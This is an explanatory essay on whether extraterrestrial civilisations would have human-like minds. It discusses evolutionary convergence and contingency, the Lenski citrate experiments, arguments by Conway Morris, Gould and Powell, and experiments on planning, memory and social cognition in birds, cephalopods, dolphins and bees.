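# Would other evolved civilisations have minds like ours?

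## What is inferred, and from what

Astrobiologists, who study life in the universe, have long argued about whether members of a society that evolved elsewhere and can build radio telescopes would think and feel as humans do, and care about the same things. Nobody has found such a society, so researchers work from indirect evidence, chiefly the history of life on Earth and the behaviour and brains of other animals, and from philosophical work on what a mind is.

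A technological civilisation is a society able to build devices such as radio telescopes. The astrophysicist Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, gives a practical reason for this definition: astronomers can use their own telescopes to look for others. The definition requires almost nothing of the builders' minds beyond the ability to build such devices.

### The inference in steps

The case for similar minds usually runs like this:

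1. Natural selection shapes complex life on any planet that has it.
2. Natural selection produces intelligence repeatedly.
3. Some intelligent lineages go on to build technological civilisations.
4. Therefore those civilisations consist of minds similar to one another, and to ours.

Step 1 is the most secure. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum defends it in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Arik Kershenbaum on Why Alien Life May Be Like Life on Earth* (2021). He argues that complex life must begin simply, and that complexity can build up only if favourable changes persist and unfavourable ones disappear. That process is natural selection, on Earth or anywhere else. The argument doesn't show that complex life is common, and Kershenbaum thinks life on many planets probably never becomes complex.

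The word "intelligence" tends to change its meaning between steps 2 and 3. Anna Dornhaus, a biologist who studies how social insects make decisions, considers an animal more intelligent the more general its problem-solving is. Intelligence is common by that standard. Universe Today's *Alien Minds I*, a report on a 2016 workshop where Dornhaus spoke, lists tool use, planning, social learning and the recognition of individuals among the skills that researchers have found in insects, spiders and crustaceans. But Dornhaus thinks that human abilities, especially language, may be a fluke. So even if problem-solvers evolve again and again, it may be that few of them build radio telescopes.

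Step 4 has a different weakness, because the word "similar" appears in its conclusion but in none of the premises. The first three steps could all be true of a galaxy full of civilisations whose members have little in common mentally. The argument needs a further premise, that either evolution can arrive at a civilisation in only a few ways or different ways lead to the same kind of mind. In a University of Cambridge article about his book *The Runes of Evolution*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris gets from "intelligence is convergent" to a very large number of intelligences "likely to be similar to us" in three sentences. The reason he gives is that only a minute fraction of the possibilities in evolution work. His conclusion depends on whether that fraction is small enough, and small in the right respects, to make minds similar.

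### Convergence, parallelism, homology and contingency

Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Humans, whales and bats use their forelimbs for very different purposes, but the bones inside are strikingly alike (*Hands Or Wings, Flippers Or Paws?*, from the American Museum of Natural History's Darwin exhibition). These animals all descend from one ancestor that already had the limb.

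Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. The standard example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, but their last common ancestor, which lived about 550 million years ago and was possibly slug-like, did not.

In parallelism, as in convergence, similar traits evolve separately, but they do so through the same inherited genes or developmental machinery. For example, stickleback fish in isolated glacial lakes have repeatedly lost much of their pelvic armour. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that these losses came from deactivation of the same gene, *Pitx1*, which all the fish had inherited. Because the repetition depends on that shared inheritance, it is a fair guide to how sticklebacks will evolve in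 other lakes but a poor one to evolution on a planet where nothing has inherited the gene.

An outcome is contingent if it depends on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolved separately for more than 65,000 generations, and only one acquired the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Researchers restarted evolution from earlier stages of that population and found that the ability depended on certain mutations occurring first.

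Powell and Mariscal call an outcome "merely contingent" if it depends on an event that might not have happened, however probable that event was. They call it "radically contingent" if it depends on events that would be unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. Only radical contingency threatens a prediction about other planets. Life on Earth needed nucleic acids, for instance, but if those molecules form readily across the universe, this is mere contingency and does little to make life rare.

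These terms apply to a trait at a particular level of description. The wings of bats, birds and pterosaurs are homologous as forelimbs, but each group evolved wings independently, as NCSE's *What is Homology?* explains. Brigandt notes in *Homology* that the same inherited gene can help to build structures that are not homologous, and that homologous structures can develop through different genes. So the statement that two animals evolved intelligence independently is incomplete until someone specifies which of the behaviour, the brain circuits, the cell types or the genes evolved independently.

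Biologists disagree about where to draw the line between convergence and parallelism, and some don't draw one. Blount and colleagues use "convergent" for every independently derived similarity, because the distinction is often unclear in practice. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, nobody has yet investigated the underlying genetics of most reported cases. *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* (2012) concludes that the distinction has grey areas but is worth keeping. It matters for predictions about other planets because two separate origins of life would not share inherited genes and developmental machinery.

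### Five meanings of "similar mind"

Phrases such as "human-like intelligence" cover several properties, and evolution could produce some of them without the others. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives a typical list of the features that researchers attribute to the intelligence a civilisation needs: tool use and fabrication, problem solving, gaze following, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), a theory of mind (an understanding that others have thoughts), consciousness, prosociality and language. Most of these are abilities, but prosociality is at least partly about what a creature cares for, and consciousness is about whether it feels anything.

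Similarity of abilities is the easiest kind of similarity to study. Two creatures have similar abilities if they can do the same things, such as solve unfamiliar problems, make tools or learn from one another. In principle, observation and experiment can show whether they can.

Saying that two creatures have similar internal organisation is a stronger claim, because it means they do these things in the same way, with corresponding parts doing corresponding jobs. Equal performance does not establish this. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both feed by digging grubs out of dead wood. Blount and colleagues use the pair to show how ancestry limits the available tools, since primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. The same difficulty applies to minds, whose machinery is harder to see. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, observe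 that researchers who claim convergent cognition assume that very different brains can carry out the same cognitive processes. Researchers usually infer those processes from behaviour, but complex behaviour does not require complex machinery.

A shared ability may still be some evidence of shared organisation. Distantly related groups of animals have evolved flexible behaviour together with elaborate brain structures, and *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* raises the possibility that nervous systems can produce such behaviour in only a limited number of ways. If so, the evidence is stronger the fewer workable designs there are, but all the designs we know of come from one planet.

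Concepts are the categories a creature uses to sort the world, such as object, number, cause and self. Creatures whose minds are organised in the same way can still have different concepts. Babylonian astronomers, for example, had the same kind of brain as modern astronomers but no concept of a galaxy.

Values are what a creature wants and what it will give up to get it. Here too, shared concepts tell us little about whether values are shared. A poisoner and a toxicologist both understand what a lethal dose is, but they use that knowledge for different ends. An alien physicist might have our concept of energy and our equations for it, yet want nothing that any human has ever wanted.

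The last component is experience, meaning whether it feels like anything to be the creature and, if so, what. Two animals might both go to great lengths to avoid injury while only one of them feels pain, or both might feel something but have entirely different feelings. Some theorists explicitly separate these components. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* treats cognition, intelligence and consciousness as separate ingredients, and attributes minds without self-awareness to plants and insects. Few of the people who argue about extraterrestrials use "mind" so broadly, but the components can be separated without that broad definition.

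A yes or no to any one of these five therefore does not imply the same answer to the next. For example, two species with quite different brains might both put their offspring before themselves.

### How often, and how alike

A second confusion is between how often civilisations arise and how much they resemble each other. Most of the literature addresses frequency, often using the Drake equation, the astronomer Frank Drake's formula for the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that humans might communicate with. It starts from the stars and multiplies by a series of fractions, such as the share of stars with suitable planets and the share of those planets on which life begins. None of its terms describes what those civilisations' minds are like. Yet much of the best-known dispute in the field was argued in the equation's terms. In *The SETI Debate*, Sagan described the biologist Ernst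 Mayr's case as essentially a run through the Drake factors.

People have treated an answer to whether other intelligences exist as an answer to whether they resemble ours, and vice versa. Conway Morris argues that intelligences are numerous and takes them to be similar. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), Sagan recounts that the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson and others argued in the 1960s that evolution had no chance of repeating the exact path to humans, and concluded that there was no chance of extraterrestrial intelligence. Sagan replied that many different pathways, each unlikely, could still add up to a substantial probability.

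A small calculation shows why the two questions need separate answers. Call each broad kind of evolutionary path, with its own kind of body and mind, a route. Suppose that a share q1 of all civilisations arises by the first route, q2 by the second, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. Pick two civilisations at random. The chance that both took the first route is q1 × q1, the chance that both took the second is q2 × q2, and the chance that they took the same route, whichever it was, is

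q1² + q2² + q3² + …

Ecologists use the same sum to measure diversity. *Measurement of Diversity* (E. H. Simpson, 1949) showed that it ranges from 1, when every individual belongs to one group, down to 1/Z, when the population is split equally among Z groups.

If civilisations arise by three routes with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that two random civilisations took the same route is the sum of the squared shares, 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. With ten equally common routes, the chance is 0.10. Both figures stay the same if every route becomes a million times rarer, because each share is the number of civilisations from one route divided by the number from all routes, and both numbers shrink by the same factor. Civilisations could then be so scarce that no two ever exist within reach of each other, without any change in this measure of how alike a pair would be.

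The chance of a match does change if some routes become rarer than others. If only the most common of the three routes becomes ten times rarer, the shares become roughly 0.19, 0.54 and 0.27, and the chance of a match falls to 0.40. Sagan's reply to Simpson has a similar consequence. Adding more routes raises the expected number of civilisations, but if the new routes account for a fair share of the total, it also lowers the chance that any two civilisations arose by the same route, and so can make others less likely to resemble us.

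All these shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even with real shares, the sum would depend on how finely one divides the routes. Splitting the 0.7 route into seven equal parts lowers the figure from 0.54 to 0.12, though nothing in the galaxy has changed. Powell and Mariscal make the corresponding point about convergence in general. Other things being equal, the more loosely one describes a trait, the more likely evolution is to repeat it, so insulation is a safer prediction than blubber.

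The sum also describes two civilisations picked at random. For a comparison between humans and another civilisation, the relevant number is the share of the human route, which could be 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1 in the three-route example.

Civilisations that share a route may still have different minds. If civilisations from the same route always have similar minds, and those from different routes do half the time, the chance that a pair has similar minds is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.5) = 0.77. If only half of the same-route pairs are similar, and none of the others, the chance is 0.27. These proportions would presumably differ for each of the five meanings. Building a radio telescope may require much the same abilities on every route, which would raise the figure for abilities towards 1 without changing the figure for values.

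Lineweaver divides the participants in this debate into two camps. Convergentists, mostly physical scientists, expect evolution to produce something like human intelligence both here and elsewhere. They include Sagan and, though he is a palaeontologist, Conway Morris. Non-convergentists, mostly biologists, regard human intelligence as the product of a quirky series of events that will not happen again. Mayr and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould are the usual examples. The camps disagree mainly about how often such intelligence evolves. Sagan differed greatly from Conway Morris on how closely other intelligent beings would resemble us, and thought they might have "unimaginable chemistries, shapes, sizes, colors, appendages and opinions".

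## When repeated evolution is evidence of a general tendency

Nobody can rerun the history of life, but separate lineages have often faced similar problems, so biologists treat them as trials in a natural experiment. If the same outcome keeps recurring, that may be evidence that evolution has a general tendency to produce it, on other planets as well as on Earth.

That conclusion depends on how many lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the trait. Blount and colleagues give the example of sabre teeth, which evolved at least three times among the Carnivora (cats, dogs, bears and their relatives), once in an extinct group of meat-eaters called creodonts and once in South American marsupials. Five successes would show a strong tendency if ten lineages had faced the conditions that favour sabre teeth, but if five hundred had, the success rate would be only 1%. Biologists notice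 convergences after the fact and rarely know the number of failures.

It also depends on whether the trials were independent. Lineages that inherited the same equipment may reach the same outcome because of the equipment.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's catalogue

Stephen Jay Gould doubted that there was much of a general tendency. In his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. One starting point he suggested, which *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes, was the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil site about 508 million years old. Many of its animals had body plans unlike any alive today. Gould thought the survivors might have lasted because of accidents, such as unpredictable environmental catastrophes, rather than any superiority. Different accidents would have left different survivors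 with different descendants. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

Blount and colleagues point out that Gould sometimes described the experiment as a replay from identical conditions and sometimes as a replay with a small early detail changed. Another planet differs from Earth in far more than a small detail. Even if Gould was wrong about replays from the Burgess Shale, that would not settle what happens on other planets, because the animals in those seas already had nerves and muscles, and some had eyes.

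Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, answers Gould with many examples of convergent evolution. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved forms that burrow, live in trees or live in fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous mantellid frogs have a counterpart in tropical America, the poison-arrow frogs, but none in Asia. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs from which birds descend. His later book adds examples from behaviour. According to the University of Cambridge article on the book, he treats social playfulness in octopuses and some birds as a sign that intelligence is an inevitable product of evolution.

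A sceptic can object that frogs resemble other frogs because they all started as frogs. Conway Morris recognises that something like a bird may have been likely once theropods existed, but that this leaves open how likely theropods were. He therefore looks for convergence further back. *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile that was not a dinosaur, looked strikingly like some theropods. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms that separated very early in life's history, evolved rotating flagella independently. Some bacteria build many-sided protein compartments that closely resemble the coats of viruses. These older cases are better evidence than the frogs, though none of them involves minds.

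Types that evolved only once are as easy to list as cases of repeated evolution. Blount and colleagues' examples include elephants, chameleons, kiwis, the platypus and hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives). They also offer New Zealand as a test of the idea that life on Earth-like planets would look much like life here. It had no native land mammals apart from bats, and it ended up with giant flightless moas, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. The bat could also count as a case of repeated evolution, since its ecological role is something like a mouse's.

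In a 2011 post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne objects to Conway Morris's claim that every ecological niche eventually gets filled. He points out that snakes have existed for 125 million years and none eats grass. Coyne says that replying that no such niche exists would make the claim true by definition. In a comment under the post, Richard Dawkins asks for a systematic count of how often each trait has evolved. His own tallies, which count only successes, are several dozen origins for eyes, about a dozen for stings, four each for flight and echolocation, and one for language with recursive syntax.

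### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Laboratory evolution experiments provide the missing number of trials. Richard Lenski began an *E. coli* experiment in 1988 with twelve identical populations, so a trait's success rate is the fraction of those populations in which it appears. The bacteria live in broth with a little glucose. Each day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, and every 500 generations they freeze samples that they can later revive.

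In all twelve flasks, the cells became larger and grew faster, and beneficial mutations built up in many of the same genes, though rarely as the same change in the DNA. Only one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which was plentiful in the broth but which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. A weak form of the ability appeared after about 31,500 generations, and soon after generation 33,000 the flask turned cloudy with extra cells.

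Zachary Blount, a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, considered two explanations. The population might have had a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the ability easier to evolve. He revived ancestors from different dates and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, the date would make no difference. In *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017), he reports that the ability re-evolved 17 times among more than 40 trillion cells, always from ancestors of generation 20,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations.

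The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA containing *citT*, a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. The duplication put one copy under the control of a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted an equivalent of this mutation into the original strain and found a fitness advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest their method could detect. They then tested it in 23 later strains from the same population. It was harmful in 11 of them, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. In the lineage that went on to use citrate, the advantage reached about 2.4% only around generation 29,000. Early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose by far more than 1%, so competition would probably have eliminated weak citrate users before they could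 improve.

Yet the same trait can evolve quickly. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew bacteria on citrate with little or no other food and left them for a week or more between transfers. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. The four they sequenced had the same class of mutations as Lenski's citrate users. Some of the 46 came from Lenski's starting strain, although those remained weak citrate users. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's procedure, because each daily move to fresh glucose favoured bacteria that started growing at once over slow-starting citrate users.

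Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, attribute part of the delay to the strain. Lenski's bacteria had a defective gene, *dcuS*, and needed an extra mutation to use citrate efficiently. They think that if he had chosen another laboratory strain, K-12, all twelve populations would probably have acquired the trait quickly. Leon and colleagues had already argued, in reply to the fast experiments, that starvation hides any effect of evolutionary history, because if bacteria without the mutation cannot reproduce at all, the mutation is an advantage whatever else is in the genome.

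I can't see that these findings conflict as much as the two groups suggest.

Blount's replays show that history affected the outcome under Lenski's conditions, but the direct-selection experiments show that strong enough selection can make that history almost irrelevant.

Gould's supporters can point to the other eleven populations, which started out identical and, according to Minnich and Hovde, still had no citrate users some 20 years later. They can even cite the defective *dcuS* gene, since a delay caused by an ancestor's loss of five letters of DNA is also contingency. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations happened by chance but calls the result "of only parochial relevance". The vast majority of other microorganisms can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria.

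Neither side can apply the result directly to another planet, because all 46 fast mutants came from strains that had inherited *citT*. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues tried a strain that lacked the gene, they got no citrate users.

### How independent were the trials?

Wild lineages also share much of what they inherit. In *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, Orgogozo (2015) surveyed genetic differences in animals, plants and yeasts and found that distinct groups have often evolved similar traits through separate mutations in the same genes. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies and comparisons from nature, and found that close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones.

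Selection can make populations similar again after they have evolved separately for a short time. In one experiment, bacteria from Lenski's twelve populations had spent 2,000 generations on glucose and differed greatly in how well they grew on another sugar, maltose. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness had become much more similar. Differences seem harder to undo when populations have evolved separately for longer or in more contrasting environments.

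The anole lizards of the Caribbean show how inheritance can make evolution more likely to repeat itself. On each of the larger islands, anoles have separately evolved long-legged species that run on the ground and short-legged species that live on twigs. Blount suggests in *American Scientist* that this was easy to repeat because the first colonists already had the necessary body parts, and selection only had to change the proportions. But many mainland anoles don't fit the island categories, according to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, so the pattern has limits even within this one group of lizards.

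Lineweaver extends the point to all the catalogued cases of convergence. Life on Earth is about 4 billion years old, and the lineages that separately evolved eyes split only about 500 million years ago, so they shared the same ancestors for about 88% of life's history. Those ancestors had already evolved light-sensitive proteins and many of the genetic controls later used to build eyes. Because the lineages inherited these, their eyes did not evolve fully independently.

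Lineweaver compares the inherited controls to a limited set of toggle switches. Thousands of species adapted using the same switches, so some were bound to end up alike. He applies this to the large brains of dolphins and humans, which both developed from the small brain of a common ancestor that lived about 85 million years ago. Extraterrestrials would have inherited none of these switches. He adds that heads, which human-like intelligence probably requires, evolved only once, though he allows that animals with heads may have prevented other lineages from evolving them.

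The 12% figure is a crude measure of dependence because it measures shared time rather than shared parts. Life was single-celled for most of the shared 3.5 billion years, and octopuses and humans evolved their lenses after the two lineages split. Two lineages could share 99% of their history and still evolve lenses separately. The argument shows that a long list of convergences from one planet is weaker evidence than its length suggests, but it doesn't show that extraterrestrials would lack eyes or large brains.

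Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Someone who wants to know about a country's pupils learns less from forty pupils at one school than from forty at different schools. If *n* is the number of pupils and *r* is the correlation between pupils at the same school, the sample is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent pupils. Now treat Earth as the school and forty separate origins of a trait as the pupils. If *r* is 0.1, the forty origins are worth about eight independent cases. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth about two, and no number of further examples from Earth could raise the figure above two. Nobody knows the real values. But *r* should be low for a trait that physics favours everywhere, and high for one that depends on what life on Earth happened to inherit.

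### Powell's case for minds

The philosopher Russell Powell accepts much of the criticism of the catalogue but thinks minds may well be common. In *Contingency and convergence*, Powell (2020) asks whether convergent evolution can reveal laws of life that hold beyond Earth. The John Templeton Foundation website has a summary of the project that sets out his reasoning.

Powell first defends Gould in part, arguing that people who cite convergence against him often fail to distinguish it from parallelism. He then looks for cases where physics explains more of the similarity than shared inheritance does, and settles on senses that form an image of the surroundings. The laws of physics allow only a limited number of ways to do this, and several have evolved on Earth. Vertebrates, arthropods such as spiders and insects, and cephalopods such as octopuses all have image-forming eyes.

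Powell connects image-forming senses with complex cognition, more sophisticated goal-directed behaviour and consciousness, and so argues that minds evolved separately in several groups of animals. He concludes that if complex multicellular life is common in the universe, intelligent and sentient species probably are too. The step from image-forming senses to minds is less secure than his argument about optics, because an eye with a lens doesn't guarantee much of a mind. Box jellyfish have such eyes but no central brain.

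Powell makes an exception for cumulative culture, the build-up of skills and knowledge over generations beyond what one individual could invent. He thinks it depends on a peculiar set of contingencies, so technological species are probably rare. If he is right, convergence is evidence about minds in general but not about the abilities that separate a civilisation's members from other intelligent animals.

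A critical reviewer of the book accuses Powell of ignoring contrary evidence at key points, along with other plausible ways of thinking about life's history. The reviewer calls the result at best a weak "how possibly" argument, one that describes how something could have happened without showing that it did. The reviewer also finds the book anthropocentric because it treats humans as both continuous with other animals and unique. That charge would not make Powell's conclusions false, but it does point to a possible bias in the evidence, since researchers who start from human abilities will notice how octopuses resemble us and may miss octopus abilities that we lack.

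### Convergence without shared ancestry

A convergence is the strongest evidence about unrelated life when the lineages inherited little of what produced it. The camera eye meets this standard fairly well. Octopuses and humans evolved theirs separately, and the light-sensitive cells face the incoming light in an octopus eye but face away from it in a human eye. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes convergences as almost always inexact, and in this case the difference suggests that the two eyes did not simply develop from the same inherited plan.

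There should also be a reason for the repetition that would hold on a planet with different biochemistry. A lens bends light in the same way everywhere, so the octopus is decent evidence that extraterrestrial animals could evolve eyes that focus an image. It is poor evidence that those eyes would use the same light-sensitive proteins as ours, because octopuses and vertebrates inherited those proteins from a common ancestor.

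To estimate how likely such eyes are to evolve, one would also have to count the lineages that could have benefited from them but never evolved them. The estimate would apply only under similar conditions. Animals in a dark ocean under kilometres of ice, for example, might have little use for a lens.

The same standard applies to minds. Octopuses and humans both think with nerve cells, but they inherited those cells from a common ancestor, so the similarity is no evidence that extraterrestrials would think with them too. A shared way of solving a problem would be better evidence if the two lineages had evolved the necessary circuits separately and the problem had few other solutions. Recursive language can't be tested this way because it has only one known origin.

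## Similar abilities in distantly related animals

Experiments have found several supposedly human abilities in animals only distantly related to us. The longer ago an animal's lineage separated from ours, the more time there was for such an ability to evolve separately. Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, put the last common ancestor of humans and dolphins at over 95 million years ago, somewhat earlier than Lineweaver does. Pendleton and Clayton report in *Time in mind* (2026) that birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) over 550 million years ago. Our last common ancestor with octopuses is also our last common ancestor with bees.

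### Memory for what, where and when

People remember particular events, such as yesterday's lunch, and can feel as if they are reliving them. No agreed test exists for that feeling in an animal that can't speak, so researchers test only whether the animal remembers what happened, where and when. They call this ability episodic-like memory.

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed in 1998 that California scrub-jays, which hide food and return for it later, can remember what they hid and how long ago. The jays hid wax worms and peanuts, then searched for them after either 4 or 124 hours. One group had learned that worms rot during the longer wait, while the other had always recovered fresh worms. After 4 hours, both groups preferred to look for worms. After 124 hours, the group that had learned worms rot switched to peanuts, while the other kept looking for worms. The experimenters removed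 all the food before each test so the birds couldn't find it by smell. Pendleton and Clayton report that about six of the eight birds in each group made the predicted first search.

The jays could also reinterpret an old memory. In a later experiment, they hid crickets and peanuts. Some then learned from a different tray that crickets go bad within three days, and when they returned to the earlier hiding places, they looked for the peanuts. Birds that had found the crickets in the different tray still fresh looked for crickets. A habit fixed at the time of hiding would not produce that difference.

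Cuttlefish pass a similar test. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (*Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, 2021) tested six young and six old cuttlefish, nearly all of which preferred live shrimp to prawn meat. The animals learned that after a first meal, prawn meat became available again within an hour but shrimp only after three hours. During the test, the experimenters moved the feeding places every day, so each animal had to remember where it had found each food that day and how long ago. They put the food in the water only after the animal had chosen. Both age groups reached the target of eight correct choices in ten.

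Jays and humans may have inherited some version of this kind of memory from the common ancestor of birds and mammals, rather than evolving it separately, since rats, magpies and zebrafish have also passed what-where-when tests. *Why might animals remember?* points out that food-storing birds also rely on the hippocampus, the brain region that human episodic memory depends on. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, so they are a better case for independent evolution, though Pendleton and Clayton allow that all these groups could have inherited some basic operations from a common ancestor.

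Studies of apes, our closest relatives, have had mixed results. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that the animals instead found the rewards by associating them with locations. Scrub-jays may have more use for this kind of memory, because they store food that rots and that other birds steal.

### Planning and choosing tools

Scrub-jays also seem to prepare for the next day. Eight of them learned that one of two rooms never had breakfast. One evening they unexpectedly received food they could store, and hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. Canada jays did not behave this way in a similar experiment, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*.

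Critics suspected that such results reflected a specialised instinct for storing food. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore gave five ravens two tasks unlike anything ravens normally do. One was to open a box with a stone, and the other was to trade a token with a person for food. After training, each raven chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, well before it could use the object. In two of the tests, the tray also held a piece of food less attractive than the eventual reward. When the tray held no tool or token, the ravens took this food every time.

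| Test | Times ravens chose the tool | Times ravens chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute wait, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Shorter wait, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath found that, in tests of planning, ravens did at least as well as apes with tools, and better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees at trading. They conclude that planning evolved independently in the crow family. Monkeys fail the same kinds of task, which suggests that the ability was not inherited from the common ancestor of birds and mammals. But squirrel monkeys have passed a different test of planning.

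A simpler explanation is that the ravens had come to like the stone and the token because only those objects had ever brought them food. Kabadayi and Osvath answer that a bird with a fixed liking would choose the object equally often whatever the wait, but the ravens chose it more often when the wait was shorter. That isn't conclusive, because in the short-wait test the ravens walked past the box or the trader on their way to the tray, and the reminder might have made the object more attractive.

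Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, dealt with this problem by making every tool useful at some point. The team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, and it preregistered the experiment. Nine crows began the training and four completed it. In each test, a crow saw one of two devices containing meat, one that worked with a stone and the other with a hook. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose between a stone, a hook, a stick, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the device. Guessing would average two correct choices in ten. Three crows scored nine, seven and seven, and the fourth scored three. A crow that followed past rewards would have taken the stick, which had earned the most food in the preceding stage of training.

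Even so, the crows may not have been thinking about the future. They already knew which tool worked each device, so they could have remembered the device and picked the matching tool. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out learned associations. They suggest a test in which the experimenter visibly removes or destroys the device before the crow chooses. A crow that is preparing for a later task should then take the apple.

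New Caledonian crows can also solve problems that have several stages. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave them tasks in which they had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, tested seven crows on tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. Wimpenny and colleagues warn that a range of mental processes could produce this behaviour, including some that involve no planning.

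Cephalopods show less evidence of planning, but they have self-control. In one experiment, cuttlefish waited about 50 to 130 seconds for better food, and those that waited longer tended to be better at unlearning an association that was no longer rewarded.

### Understanding other animals

Scrub-jays that have stolen food take precautions against theft. Once alone, they moved about two items on average if another bird had watched them hide the food, and almost none if they had hidden it in private. The share of food they moved rose from 6–8% to 28% in a Cambridge experiment and 44% in one at Davis, California. The jays may understand what the watcher knows, or they may follow a learned rule about moving food hidden in company. Such a rule would have to be fairly elaborate, because what they do depends on who was watching.

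Barton and Barrett note that great apes can anticipate where someone with a false belief about an object's location will search for it. Yet *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes decades of research on chimpanzees as a stalemate between researchers who think chimpanzees understand what others believe and want, and those who think the animals have only learned which actions tend to follow which visible cues. The philosopher Marta Halina objects that experimenters have properly tested the first explanation, while its opponents usually devise the second after seeing the results.

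Dolphins are unusually good at imitation. In one experiment, two dolphins floated side by side, and a partition hid each dolphin's trainer from the other dolphin. One dolphin performed an action, and the second dolphin's trainer signalled it to copy the action or do something else. Both dolphins managed this with familiar and new actions. They could also imitate people, using their tails in place of legs. According to Marino and colleagues, wild dolphins form alliances of alliances, which are rare outside our own species, and seem to learn from one another how to probe crevices for prey with a sponge.

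Two bottlenose dolphins have also passed the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to inspect a mark on its own body. Researchers long took passing as a sign of self-awareness. Marino and colleagues mention only humans, great apes and elephants as sharing the dolphins' ability, but cleaner fish have since passed versions of the test. Either fish have more self-awareness than most people assumed, or animals can pass with less self-awareness than the test was meant to detect.

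### Rules and flexible learning in bees

Bees can learn a general relation, such as "same" or "different", as well as a particular cue. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to enter a maze past a coloured panel and then choose the path marked with the same colour. The bees then matched striped patterns, which they had never seen in training. Other bees learned to choose the path that did not match.

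A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so these bees may detect a match by much simpler means than people use when they reason about whether two things are the same. The bees may therefore lack a concept of sameness, though it is natural to credit them with one.

Bee species also differ in how flexibly they behave. Bumblebees can learn from one another how to rob flowers of nectar, and can reverse a preference when it no longer brings a reward. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* cites research in which honeybees did neither, and links the difference to the bees' origins, because flowers are patchier in the temperate regions where bumblebees evolved than in the tropics, where honeybees did.

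### What selects for these abilities

Biologists have proposed several causes. According to social intelligence hypotheses, animals in complex groups benefit from keeping track of allies, rivals and relationships. Ecological hypotheses emphasise food that is hard to get, such as nuts that an animal has to crack or grubs it has to pull out of wood. A broader idea, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the environmental complexity thesis, is that cognition is useful when conditions vary in ways that matter to the animal and reliable cues indicate what those conditions are.

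These causes often occur together. Spotted hyenas can open a puzzle box that striped hyenas can't, and they both have a more complicated social life and hunt larger prey than striped hyenas do. Apes, crows and dolphins all live in complex societies, and many of them also deal with food that is scattered, hidden or hard to catch.

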